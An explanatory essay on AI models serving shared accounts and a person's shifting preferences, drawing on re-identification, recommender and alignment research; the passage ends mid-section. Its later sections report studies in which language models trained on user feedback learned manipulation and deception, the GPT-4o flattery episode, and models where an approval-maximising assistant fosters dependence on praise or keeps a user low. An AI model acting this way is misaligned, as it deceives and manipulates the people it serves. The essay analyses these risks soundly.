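Unlike a film service, an assistant has people's own words. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied services that remove a user's name and internet address before passing a message to a company such as OpenAI. They tested whether the company could still link the message to someone whose earlier chats it had.

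The researchers collected more than 175,000 real conversations from over 25,000 users, keeping only what the users had typed. An embedding model turned each conversation into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and style. In the simplest attack, the researchers attributed each anonymous conversation to the known user with the closest conversation, or to nobody if even that conversation was too far away.

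The attack correctly identified 50% to 75% of about 30 known software developers in at least one of their conversations with coding agents. It identified up to 10% of 500 to 1,500 known users of a general chatbot. In both cases, the researchers set the attack so that it wrongly named someone for no more than 10% of the users who had no earlier history. Developers may be easier to recognize because they return to the same project, although the researchers had removed file paths, web addresses and repository names.

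"At least one conversation" is a lenient standard for a household, where the assistant must recognize Tom nearly every time. Pham and colleagues also tested grouping conversations by author without any known history, a task closer to the one Ruth's assistant would face. They scored each conversation on how much of its group came from the same author and how much of that author's activity the group included. The combined score was 0.4 to 0.6 out of 1, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for random grouping.

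Telling users apart in a household would be easier because the assistant has to choose among three people rather than hundreds, but harder because relatives share a town, a kitchen and often a topic. The general chatbot data can't settle the matter, because Pham and colleagues had to define a user as an internet address plus browser details, so two people at the same computer would count as one author. The study shows that chat text carries information about who wrote it, but it doesn't test whether a system can separate people who share an account.

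### Guessing an account's age

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using behavioural signals such as the times of day the account is active and patterns of use over time. ChatGPT would then apply extra protections to likely minors.

Estimating whether an account belongs to an adult is different from attribution, which means estimating who is typing. A single age estimate for everything under Ruth's login will be wrong for either Ruth or Tom. If the system classifies the account as an adult's, Tom gets an adult's assistant. If Tom's chemistry homework leads the system to classify it as a minor's, Ruth loses access to material she is entitled to see. She could correct that by proving her age, but this would confirm the account as an adult's and leave Tom without the protections for minors. In most households, the estimate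 would probably reflect whoever uses the account most, as with any other pooled estimate.

### The privacy cost of getting it right

If an assistant could accurately tell who was using an account, it could keep Tom's questions from affecting Ruth's answers. The company would also learn that a teenager lives in the house, when he is awake and what he worries about. It knows less about each of them as long as their activity stays mixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sharing an account may partly protect privacy, even if people don't think of it that way, because it helps hide who lives in a household.

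Removing names doesn't restore that protection. When Zhang and colleagues split one Netflix account, half of the eight films most clearly assigned to one user were children's and family films, and half of those assigned to the other were dramas. The split suggested a child and an adult, though the system had no data on age. The researchers note that such information has commercial value for targeted advertising, and that anyone could apply the method to a public set of ratings.

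The main argument for telling users apart is that it could protect privacy within the home. White and colleagues see separating people's searches as a way to keep one person's sensitive information from reaching another on the same machine. This is a real benefit, particularly for an assistant that might mention Ruth's doctor to a guest. But protecting Ruth from Anders this way gives the company a more detailed record of both. At the accuracy reported so far, the protection would also often fail. If the software mistakes Anders for Ruth, the assistant will treat him as her and could reveal her information to him.

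The company may also use attribution for purposes that the household wouldn't choose. Jiang and colleagues present their method partly as a way to recover revenue lost to account sharing and to design new prices. A service could detect that three people use Ruth's subscription and charge her more without improving the assistant's answers. People who live alone could also be charged more, because detectors flag some of their accounts as shared.

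Consent is harder to obtain than for ordinary personalization. Ruth accepted the company's terms when she opened the account, but Anders didn't, and Tom may be too young to. They also can't easily avoid recognition by disguising their writing. Pham and colleagues tried rewriting messages in a uniform formal style and, separately, replacing identifying details and removing habits such as emoji and catchphrases. Neither approach meaningfully changed how often the attack identified people.

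How much a system needs to infer depends on what it does with the result. To choose between two sets of dinner preferences, the assistant needs only a temporary guess about which set fits the current conversation. A company that also stores an age, a daily schedule or a permanent profile for each person is keeping more than this task requires.

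## Is it two people, or one person in different moods?

Software that separates the users of an account looks for distinct groups of activity, so it can count one person as two when that person's preferences change with mood. The same person might, for example, want thorough answers at work and light entertainment late at night.

### Two explanations for one log

Suppose Ruth's account contains these six requests:

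| Time | Request |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10:10 | Explain every clause of this rental contract |
| Monday, 22:40 | Name one funny film, no explanation |
| Tuesday, 11:30 | Compare these insurance offers in detail |
| Tuesday, 23:05 | Suggest a scary film in one line |
| Wednesday, 9:50 | Go through this budget step by step |
| Wednesday, 22:15 | Give me a quick joke for a birthday card |

Perhaps Ruth uses the account by day and wants detail 90% of the time, while Tom uses it in the evening and wants a short answer 90% of the time. Or perhaps Ruth is the only user, and she wants detail 90% of the time by day and a short answer 90% of the time in the evening. Under either explanation, each request had a 0.9 probability of asking for the length it did, so the probability of all six is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

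A thousand more requests in the same pattern wouldn't help. The rule for updating a belief on new evidence is

odds of two people after the log = odds before × (probability of the log with two people / probability of the log with one)

The fraction equals 1, so the odds don't change. If a company assumes that half of its accounts are shared, it will still put the chance that this one is shared at one half after reading the log. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The two explanations predict the same data, so the data can't show which is right.

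Real logs are rarely this evenly balanced. For example, activity around the clock makes a second user more likely, but a system that relies on such patterns can still be wrong about a particular account.

### The same ambiguity in the research

Some researchers openly accept the ambiguity. In *Personalized Video Recommendations for Shared Accounts*, Yang, Sarkhel and colleagues aim to recommend videos to whoever is watching. They define a "persona" as a distinct set of preferences within an account, and explain in a footnote that they use "persona" and "person" interchangeably because their method also applies to one person with several personas.

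The researchers simulated 600 users who each preferred one genre on one device and another genre on a second device. They treated these users as shared accounts, but the same data could describe people living alone who watch comedy on their phones and drama on their televisions. The method predicted ratings much better than competing methods, and its accuracy would be the same under either description.

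Yang and colleagues also used a month of real viewing data, with 401,844 sessions on 12,022 accounts. The data didn't record who was watching. The method slightly outperformed a standard recommender overall, and the advantage came from accounts in which it found more than five personas. They say these accounts might be shared, or their owners might have different preferences in different situations.

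They also merged pairs of real accounts to test whether the method could separate them. They chose accounts with fairly uniform viewing, which excluded the people most likely to resemble several users. Even so, the method scored only about 0.69 out of 1 on a measure of how well it avoided splitting an original account.

The web search study by White and colleagues did have a record of who was searching, and its best model still wrongly flagged 18% of single-searcher machines as shared. The rate depended on the evidence the model used:

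| Evidence | Single-searcher machines flagged as shared |
|---|---|
| All features | 18% |
| Timing | 20% |
| Topics | 22% |
| Sites visited and reading level | 22% |
| Amount and style of searching | 28% |
| Mentions of family or housemates | 8% |

Timing, topics and style all vary within one person's week, and each clue often led to one person's machine being wrongly flagged as shared. Mentions of other people produced fewer of these false alarms but missed most of the shared machines. The full model's most useful clue was the number of four-hour blocks with searches, and its correlation with sharing was only 0.18. Many people who searched alone must therefore have spread their searches over the day as households do.

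White and colleagues didn't investigate why the model got particular machines wrong, so their results don't show how many of the false alarms came from changing moods or routines. Some may have been correct, if a second person had searched without telling the panel's software.

False alarms become a bigger problem where sharing is rarer than the 56.5% in that panel. If only 200 of 1,000 accounts were shared, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 179 of them, along with 144 of the 800 single-user accounts. About 45% of the flagged accounts would have only one user.

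### How much does one person vary?

People don't give perfectly consistent ratings even when nothing obvious has changed. When they rate the same film on separate occasions, their scores typically differ by about 0.6 to 0.8 points. (This is a root-mean-square difference, which gives large gaps extra weight.)

Two perfectly consistent people could produce a difference of that size. Suppose Ruth always rates a film one point higher than Tom, and each is equally likely to answer when the service asks. If it asks about the same film twice, the same person will answer both times in half of cases, and the ratings will match. Otherwise they will differ by one point. The root-mean-square difference is √½, or about 0.7. A service that saw only the account's ratings couldn't tell whether it had two users with slightly different tastes or one user with ordinary inconsistency.

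Choices vary even more than ratings do, at least in music. *Modeling Music-Selection Behavior in Everyday Life* (Greb, Steffens and Schlotz, 2019) followed 119 people for ten days. A phone app prompted them 14 times a day to report whether they were listening to music, what they were doing and how they felt. They also described the music on eight scales, such as sad to happy and peaceful to aggressive. The analysis covered 2,674 occasions when they had chosen the music themselves.

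The researchers then split the variation in those descriptions into two parts:

share due to the person = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

Differences between people accounted for 8% of the variance on the peaceful-to-aggressive scale, 24% on the rhythm scale, and an average of 16% across all eight scales. The other 84%, on average, was variation within the same person from one occasion to another.

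If we apply that average to pairs of choices, the expected squared difference between two choices by one listener is 84% of that between choices by two listeners picked at random. The typical difference is therefore about 92% (√0.84) as large, so one person's music on two occasions differed nearly as much as two strangers' music did.

The 84% figure may not apply directly to a household account, because it includes imprecision in the participants' descriptions as well as real changes in what they wanted. The participants were also heavy listeners, with an average age of 24, and the scales didn't record which artists or genres they chose. Ruth might play calm music in the morning and loud music at night, but all of it by singers Tom has never heard of. Another two-week study, *Music listening patterns and their associations with mood regulation*, attributes a larger share of the variation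 to differences between people, including 30% for tempo, compared with 10% on the slow-to-fast scale used by Greb and colleagues. Most of the variation in tempo was still within individuals.

### Does mood explain the changes?

Researchers who have measured or induced mood have not found that sad people reliably choose sad songs. So even a system with some measure of mood can't rely on that pattern to check whether a change of mood explains a change of taste.

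In the study by Greb and colleagues, people in a better mood chose happier music, but the effect was small. After the researchers accounted for other influences, a one-point improvement in mood was associated with music that was 0.14 points happier on a seven-point scale. People's reasons for listening, such as wanting to move to the music or let their minds wander, predicted their choices better than mood did.

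The best-known theory, mood management theory, predicts a different pattern. It holds that people choose media that improve their mood and keep them neither bored nor overexcited, so a sad person should look for something cheerful. Gong, Huskey and colleagues (2023) describe the evidence for its main claims as mixed. *Revisiting the Digital Jukebox in Daily Life* tested the theory by combining 6,864 surveys from 144 listeners with records of what they played on Spotify over two weeks. The results mostly did not support the theory, whether listeners picked the music themselves or played Spotify's personalized recommendations.

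Laboratory experiments don't agree on how mood affects music choice either. In *How current mood state influences song selection behaviors*, researchers put people in a happy, neutral, sad or angry mood and asked how much they wanted to hear various songs. Participants preferred positive songs to negative ones whatever their mood. In the three experiments of *Re-exploring the influence of sad mood on music preference* (2012), however, sad participants strongly avoided happy songs, apparently because choosing them felt inappropriate, but did not reliably choose sad songs instead.

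Knobloch (2003), in *Mood Adjustment via Mass Communication*, proposed that people also choose music to prepare for a coming activity, and tested the idea by leading participants to expect either something enjoyable or a task on which they would have to perform. At a video rental store, customers who felt angry and bored chose fewer dramas and those who felt calm chose more comedies, but choices also varied with whether customers would be watching alone.

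One person's choices vary a great deal, so an assistant can't assume that every change of taste means someone else is using the account or device. But mood predicts those choices poorly, so a different mood could explain almost any change, and the assistant would have trouble ruling it out.

### Which signals could separate the cases?

To tell two people from one, a system needs evidence that a change of mood is unlikely to produce.

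The simplest way to tell users apart is for them to say who they are. If someone types "this is Tom", the assistant learns that a second person uses the account and who is typing now. But people may forget to say when they hand over the tablet, and one user could claim to be another.

An assistant can use a person's voice to infer both who is speaking and what mood they are in, without anyone giving a name. Ruth may speak faster when she is annoyed, but that doesn't make her sound like her teenage son. Voice is less reliable in a noisy kitchen or when relatives sound alike, and it is no help with typed messages.

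Contradictory facts can also reveal a second user. If one chat contains "I'm fifteen" and another from the same week contains "I'm forty-four", a change of mood can't explain the difference. But the assistant has to check that both statements describe the person typing, because Ruth might write "I'm fifteen" while helping Tom with an application. Weaker contradictions prove less, since someone who calls herself vegetarian on Monday and asks for a steak restaurant on Wednesday may be booking for a guest.

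Suppose that over a year 20% of two-person accounts contain a clear contradiction about age, but only 1% of one-person accounts do. Finding one multiplies the odds that two people share the account by 20, raising an initial 50% chance to about 95%. Finding none multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.99, lowering the same 50% only to about 45%. A contradiction would therefore be strong evidence of sharing, but its absence would be only weak evidence that one person uses the account alone.

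Overlapping sessions can also suggest that more than one person is using an account. If a request comes from Ruth's phone at her office while someone types on the tablet at home, at least two people are probably using the account. Activity on two devices in the same room is much weaker evidence, since one person can use both. The system also has to exclude tasks that an agent carries out on its own while its owner is elsewhere.

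This evidence is unavailable when people take turns on a single device. In the data from White and colleagues, 97% of search sessions involved only one person, and the researchers attributed the rest to errors in dividing the sessions. One user therefore nearly always took over from another between sessions, and a system would detect only a pause.

Contradictory facts and overlapping sessions can reveal a second user, but neither shows who wrote the latest message.

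### Why topic, tone and hour can't settle it

The topic, tone and hour of messages can all change when one person's situation changes. Ruth may write long, polite messages about contracts in the morning and short, impatient ones about films at night. A different person can also take over without any of these changing. Tom may ask about a contract too, if he has a summer job.

Combining these clues may make a system more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose each clue, taken alone, doubles the odds that two people use the account. Three independent clues would multiply the odds by eight. But if Ruth's topic, tone and hour all change because she has finished work, the three clues mostly repeat the same information, and together they may do little more than double the odds. A system that treated them as independent would raise its estimate from 50% to 89%, when the evidence justified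 only about 67%.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if two personas always appear at the same times, in the same places and on the same devices, no model can tell from context alone which one is present. Ruth and Tom, who both use the family tablet after dinner, come close to that case.

Habits of spelling or phrasing may change less with mood than tone does. But Pham and colleagues didn't test whether chat text can distinguish two people in one home from one person in two moods.

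### When the answer is the same either way

For many requests, the assistant doesn't need to know which explanation is right. If someone asks Ruth's account for a film at half past ten on Thursday night, under either explanation of the log there is a 90% chance that they want a short answer, so the assistant can give a short answer whether it is talking to Tom or to Ruth after work.

Whether separate profiles improve such predictions depends on how different the profiles are and how much data supports them. Suppose an account has n ratings of thrillers, half from each of two profiles whose true averages differ by δ stars. Individual ratings scatter around each average with a standard deviation of σ. If the service uses the account's overall average to estimate one profile's average, the expected squared error is

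pooled error = δ²/4 + σ²/n

If it uses only that profile's own ratings, the error is

separate error = 2σ²/n

Separating the ratings removes the error from mixing them but leaves half as much data for each estimate. It helps when the difference between the two averages, δ, is greater than 2σ/√n, where σ is the scatter and n is the number of ratings. If the scatter is one star, the averages have to differ by more than half a star with 16 ratings, or a fifth of a star with 100.

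The formula is the same whether the profiles represent two people or one person's moods. But it assumes that the service sorts the ratings correctly and knows which profile applies now, so it understates how hard separation is. On the real viewing data, Yang and colleagues found that a recommender that split each account into clusters and treated each one as a separate user did worse than one that left accounts whole. They think the clusters had too little data to learn from.

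### What each mistake costs

The distinction matters more when the assistant uses facts about a person. Ruth's taste in films may change between morning and night, but her age, her allergies and the promises she has made don't. When Tom takes over the tablet, all of these may be different.

If the system treats Ruth's moods as separate people, it splits up facts that belong together. Suppose she mentions her doctor's advice about salt during a morning chat about work. The system saves the advice in a profile for a serious daytime user and creates another profile for the person who jokes about films at night. When Ruth asks for a late snack, the assistant uses the second profile, which doesn't include the advice. She may not notice the gap, because the assistant still uses the advice every morning.

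If the system treats Ruth and Tom as one person with two moods, it uses facts about one in conversations with the other when it shouldn't. For example, if it mistakes Tom for Ruth in a playful mood, it may show him her medical information.

The cost of each mistake depends on the information involved:

| Information | One person treated as two | Two people treated as one |
|---|---|---|
| Taste in films | Each profile learns more slowly | One person gets suggestions meant for the other |
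| Anders's peanut allergy | The assistant may suggest peanuts when his mood changes | Others miss out on peanuts, or someone else's statement overrides the allergy |
| Ruth's medical advice | She has to repeat it, or gets unsuitable suggestions | Tom or Anders may learn about it |
| Ruth's permission to spend money | She has to give it again | Tom may spend her money |

Allergies show that neither mistake is always safer. If the assistant keeps Anders's peanut allergy on a pooled profile and avoids peanuts for everyone, Ruth loses little. Splitting Anders into two users could be dangerous, because the assistant might suggest food with peanuts when it uses the profile that lacks his allergy. But pooling can also be dangerous, because software that assumes one user may delete the allergy if Ruth later writes that she has none.

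Private information, however, is a reason to keep profiles separate when in doubt. If the assistant wrongly separates Ruth's moods, she can usually repeat what it needs to know. If it wrongly merges Ruth with Anders and tells him about her health, deleting the note afterwards won't undo the disclosure. Even if the system were right 90% of the time when it identified the person typing as Ruth, it would risk exposing her information in one out of ten of those conversations. Few people would accept that error rate for their medical details, though it might be acceptable for film suggestions.

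Consent also doesn't pass from the person who gave it to whoever types next. Suppose Ruth has authorized the assistant to order groceries with her card. If she asks for ice cream at midnight, the request may be out of character, but it is still hers, and the assistant only has to decide which of her preferences to follow. If her son Tom types the same words, her permission may not cover the order.

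## Which of a person's changing preferences should the assistant follow?

Suppose the assistant always knows when Ruth is typing, so nobody else's wishes get mixed with hers. She can still give it conflicting instructions. Ruth is writing a novel. On a Saturday morning, after a good week, she gives the assistant a chapter and asks for the harshest criticism it can offer. She adds that it shouldn't be gentler later, even if she asks it to. On Tuesday night, after a literary agent rejects the book, she sends the same chapter and asks the assistant to tell her it's good.

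Both requests are hers, and one person's wants can vary widely between occasions. But Saturday's request was partly about Tuesday, so the assistant can't fully follow both.

### When more engagement means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe such conflicts by modeling a person as two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to whatever comes next and a reflective one that looks ahead. They compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

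Their model concerns people going through posts or videos, but it also fits a run of comforting messages. Suppose Ruth asks for reassurance on Tuesday night, gets it, and asks again. With probability p, a message appeals to her impulsive self and she asks for another without thinking. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stop. While the messages still help, each is worth v to her reflective self, and each costs W, the value of what she could be doing instead, such as sleeping. After each message, there is a probability q that another would still help. Once they stop helping, further messages only cost her W. On average,

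number of messages = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the messages that help, and the second covers those she reads only because she can't stop. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results are:

| Chance that a message hooks her (p) | Messages | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Above about 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

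In the last row, Ruth's reflective self expects the conversation to leave her worse off, so she doesn't start it. A company that tracked only the number of messages would see her use rise steadily until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only p, the value that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

More engagement can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and better messages raise q to 8/9, Ruth again reads nine messages, but her net benefit is 18 instead of 6. The company can't distinguish these cases by message count, so it would need other evidence, such as surveys. If satisfaction rises with the length of a conversation and then falls, the messages are probably valuable but hard to stop reading.

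The model is theoretical and does not measure real users. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, and so the ones that should count. That is plausible for a guest who can't stop eating chips, but less obvious for Ruth, who may have good reasons to want comfort after a rejection.

### Why asking Ruth once doesn't settle it

Research by the behavioural economist George Loewenstein and others suggests that if the assistant asked Ruth on Saturday how she wants it to treat her on a bad night, her answer would be a poor guide. People in a "hot" state, such as fear, hunger or craving, tend to underestimate how different their preferences would be in a calmer "cold" state, and vice versa. This error is known as the hot-cold empathy gap.

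Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) review the evidence in *Changing Places*. In one experiment, visitors to a campus gym imagined being lost in the woods without food or water. Among those about to exercise, 61% thought thirst would bother them more than hunger, compared with 92% of those who had just exercised. In other studies, people who had just eaten a large meal overestimated how well they would later resist tempting food, and people who weren't about to face an audience overestimated their willingness to perform in front of one.

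Van Boven and colleagues explain that emotions change what people notice, how they interpret it and what they feel inclined to do, and that people have little insight into these changes. They give the example of a teacher who criticizes students too harshly because he doesn't appreciate how anxious they are. On Saturday, Ruth may similarly be misjudging her own emotions.

The gap also appears between real and imagined choices. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, Kang and Camerer found that people paid more to avoid eating unpleasant foods when the choice was real than they said they would when it was hypothetical.

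People can also make the opposite error, so when Ruth is low on Tuesday, she may overestimate how long she will want comfort. Fewer experiments show this, perhaps because researchers have been more interested in what people do while their emotions are strong. The evidence for this error is therefore weaker than the evidence that Ruth, when confident, will misjudge what she wants when she is low.

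Having been through many bad nights may not help her either. George Loewenstein said in an interview with Social Science Space (*George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect*, 2022) that people don't seem to learn about the gap, however often their emotional state changes.

People's answers also change when nobody has tried to alter their mood. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked over 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others varied more or less at random.

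Repeating a question helps if the person's answers vary randomly. If Ruth gives her usual answer 80% of the time, the majority of five answers will match it 94% of the time. But if her answer depends on her mood, asking her on five confident Saturdays will produce the same wrong prediction five times. The assistant would have to ask her in both moods, and if the answers differed, it still wouldn't know which to follow.

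### When the assistant changes what Ruth wants

An assistant that talks to Ruth every day may also influence her preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

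Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a model they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In the standard version, an assistant takes actions that change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. In theirs, the person's way of scoring can change too, partly because an action that earns a score now may also affect how the person scores later actions.

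Suppose Ruth at first wants to improve, and rates a conversation with useful criticism at 6 and one with flattery at 2. After three flattering conversations, she comes to rely on praise and rates flattery at 9. The table compares ten conversations of each kind, using her ratings from different times.

| Whose ratings count | Ten critical conversations | Ten flattering conversations |
|---|---|---|
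| Ruth's at the time of each conversation | 60 | 3 × 2 + 7 × 9 = 69 |
| Ruth's at the end, applied to all ten | 60 | 90 |
| Ruth's at the start, applied to all ten | 60 | 20 |

An assistant that maximizes the ratings she gives at the time will flatter her, because her higher ratings later more than make up for three poorly rated conversations. With only five conversations, criticism would get the higher total, 30 to 24. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person whose preferences can change once and not change back. If the assistant can get a higher average rating after the change than before it, and it maximizes ratings over a long enough period, it will cause the change.

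Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive in Ruth's case, but it doesn't always work. A recommender that looks only one step ahead may offer clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later.

Using Ruth's initial preferences gives the better result in the table, but the assistant would keep following them even if she changed her mind. If she later decided to write purely for pleasure, it would go on criticizing her writing as if she still wanted to impress agents. And if she had relied on praise from the start, it would keep her reliant on it.

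Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either can reward unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their most cautious proposal lets the assistant act only if the person would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing, whichever preferences they came to have. In many situations, this rule would not let the assistant act at all.

Some evidence suggests that training on approval has effects of this kind. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports simulated experiments in which language models learned manipulative ways to get positive feedback. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, which OpenAI connected to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These cases show models learning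 to please people, but not that an assistant changed what real people wanted.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that the cautious proposal would often recommend doing nothing, even though influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would let an assistant try to improve a person's well-being within several limits. One restricts how far and how fast the assistant may shift the person's preferences, compared with how they would have changed under some baseline. Another requires the person to endorse the outcome at the end.

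The endorsement requirement wouldn't protect Ruth by itself, because it uses her final preferences. After ten flattering conversations, she would approve of the flattery. The limit on how far her preferences may shift would have to prevent this, but Kanwal and Tran leave open how large a shift to allow and what baseline to measure it from.

### Four ways to answer on Tuesday night

The assistant could follow one of four policies when Ruth asks it to call her chapter good:

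| Policy | What Ruth gets on Tuesday night |
|---|---|
| Follow her present mood | The praise she asks for |
| Average over time | Moderately harsh criticism |
| Condition on context | Reassurance, because the assistant has learned that she wants it on bad nights |
| Follow what she endorses on reflection | Whatever she would approve of after thinking it over calmly, which could be criticism or comfort |

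### Following her present mood

Personalized assistants do something close to this by default. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that they try to satisfy the preferences they currently infer from a user.

The best reason to do so is that Ruth knows on Tuesday how she feels. On Saturday she could only guess how she would feel, and the empathy-gap research suggests she probably guessed wrong. She is also an adult making a clear request about her own book, and if the assistant follows it, it doesn't have to decide which of her wishes is the real one.

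However, under this policy Ruth can't commit herself to anything. She asked the assistant not to go soft because she expected to be tempted, and an assistant that always obeys the latest request will ignore that instruction when it matters. She will also be worse off later if she believes the praise and sends the same weak chapter to twenty more agents. And if the developer trains the assistant on her approval at the time, the training rewards making her dependent on praise.

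### Averaging over time

If the assistant averages Ruth's requests over time, one bad night won't outweigh months of steady ambition. Averaging is the right policy if her requests vary at random around a stable preference, because the random differences cancel out.

But Ruth's requests vary with her confidence, not at random. Suppose she wants a harshness of 9 out of 10 when she is confident and 1 when she is low, and she is confident five days a week. The weighted average is (5 × 9 + 2 × 1)/7, or about 6.7. That is too mild when she is confident and much too harsh when she is low, just as an average of two people's preferences may suit neither.

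How to choose the weights is also unclear. Counting days favours the more common mood, but a bad night may matter more than an ordinary morning. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that there is no obvious answer to how much a person's past, present and future preferences should each count. If future preferences count, the assistant can also change the average by changing Ruth's preferences.

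An average also ignores the order of events. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that people can have preferences about how things unfold, such as wanting dessert only after the main course. Ruth may want comfort first and criticism two days later. The reverse order would give her the same amount of each, but nothing to help her on Tuesday.

### Conditioning on context

An assistant that follows Ruth's present mood responds to what she asks for now. One that uses context learns how her wishes vary with her situation, and it might be gentle after a rejection even before she asks, as many good friends and editors are. If she wants criticism to help her revise and comfort to help her recover, the two preferences apply to different situations, and the assistant can satisfy both.

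An assistant may come to favour one context over another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a system whose reward depends on context and that adds up its rewards across all contexts. If Ruth rates reassurance at 9 on bad nights and criticism at 6 on good mornings, the assistant earns three more points when she feels bad than when she feels good. This would give it an incentive to keep her feeling low, or to steer her towards requests that are easier to satisfy.

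They propose making the assistant do as well as it can within each context while giving it no preference between contexts. The assistant would then have no incentive to change Ruth's mood. But they say it is still unclear how to build this into a large system. A simpler safeguard is to use context-dependent rewards only in systems too limited to plan across contexts. That would rule out using them in an assistant that accompanies Ruth for years.

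Even a perfectly neutral rule would leave out part of what she said. On Saturday, she told the assistant what to do on nights like Tuesday. If the assistant files that instruction under "confident mornings", it mistakes her promise about those nights for a passing mood.

### Following what she would endorse on reflection

This policy can explain what goes wrong when Ruth reads fourteen comforting messages and wishes she had gone to bed. It also gives weight to her promise. It doesn't have to favor the preference she had on Saturday, since on reflection she might decide that criticism on the night of a rejection does her no good. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, similarly treats people's reliance on Claude as acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection.

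The main objection to the policy is that it is paternalistic. The assistant would refuse a clear request from an adult because it had guessed what she would think in a better frame of mind. That guess could reflect the assistant's own leanings. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models choices between sooner and later benefits. The models that reasoned correctly about time orientation favoured the future when they chose as AI decision makers. An assistant with that leaning might favour what Ruth wants when she makes plans over what she wants now, while she is suffering.

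The empathy gap makes the charge more serious. People usually reflect when they are calm, and calm people underestimate how strong emotions affect them. Ruth's considered judgement on Saturday is therefore biased toward her calm mood, because it is likely to give too little weight to how much harsh criticism would hurt on Tuesday.

The charge is weaker when Ruth has set the rule herself, knows that the assistant is applying it and can cancel it. The assistant is then carrying out her instruction rather than enforcing its own view of what is good for her. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* favours models that help users make "their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. Without an explicit instruction from Ruth, the assistant has much less justification for overruling her requests.

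### Tone, truth and delay

In this case, the assistant can adapt the tone and timing of its answer to the context, while following Ruth's considered wish for honesty in what it claims. On Tuesday, it could point out what really works in the chapter, remind her of Saturday's instruction, and offer to go through the problems when she is ready. This would comfort her without telling her that a weak chapter is good. Ruth might prefer this to no answer both when she is confident and when she is low, so it could pass even the cautious test that Carroll and colleagues propose.

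Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly describe a good assistant as one that admits it is uncertain about what someone wants, respects the values behind their requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them.

Some requests leave no room for such a compromise, as when Ruth tells the assistant on Tuesday night to delete the manuscript. Kanwal and Tran suggest that when an assistant is unsure what someone prefers, it should protect their future options. In Ruth's case, the assistant could hide the file and keep a copy until the weekend, as long as it tells her. If she still wants the book gone on Saturday, she has lost very little, whereas deleting it immediately could destroy years of her work.

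### Why Ruth can bind herself but Tom can't bind her

Van Boven and colleagues write that strong emotion can make someone seem like a different person. If Saturday's Ruth and Tuesday's Ruth really were two people, one would have no more right to choose harsh criticism for the other than Tom has to choose it for his mother.

But Ruth is deciding about her own life in both cases. The novel, the career and the hurt feelings are all hers, so she can accept a painful evening in exchange for a better book. Tom could impose the pain on her without sharing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a related warning against treating a person as a collection of separate moments, because that ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person. Ruth can carry out a plan only if her decisions on one day have some authority on the next.

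Tom would also have to guess what Ruth wants, and he could guess wrong even if he meant well. The review *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* describes how people who make decisions for patients may project their own preferences onto them, and tend to rate the patients' quality of life lower than the patients do themselves. Ruth has the authority to make some of Tom's choices because she is his parent, but sharing an account doesn't give Tom similar authority over her.

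Carroll and colleagues note that combining one person's preferences over time resembles combining those of several people, but is harder because the assistant can affect which preferences the person will have. If Ruth and Tom disagree, each can object when the assistant favours the other. But if the assistant gradually changes Ruth until she wants only praise, she will no longer have the preferences that would have made her object.

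Ruth's authority over her later self has limits, since she may have misjudged what she was agreeing to. An instruction to withhold false praise puts little strain on her on a bad night, but an instruction to keep criticizing her however upset she becomes puts much more, and the assistant should let her cancel that one at once. The assistant has the best grounds for holding her to Saturday's instruction if she has also confirmed it on a bad night.

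## What should an assistant do when it does not know who is asking?

On Thursday evening someone types "What should I have for dinner?" on the family tablet. The account's notes list vegetarian food, less salt, steak and a peanut allergy. Ruth, Tom or Anders could have written the message, and the assistant has to reply before it knows which of them did.

Recommender systems face the same problem whenever someone turns on a shared television. *Top-N recommendation for shared accounts* (Verstrepen and Goethals, 2015) presents a method for serving everyone on an account when the system has no contextual information to tell them apart. The method produces one list for the whole account without determining who is watching.

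### Three ways a shared list fails

Suppose Tom has watched eight thrillers on the family's streaming account and Ruth has watched two cartoons. An ordinary item-based recommender scores a new film by adding up its similarities to the films already on the account. This can go wrong in three ways:

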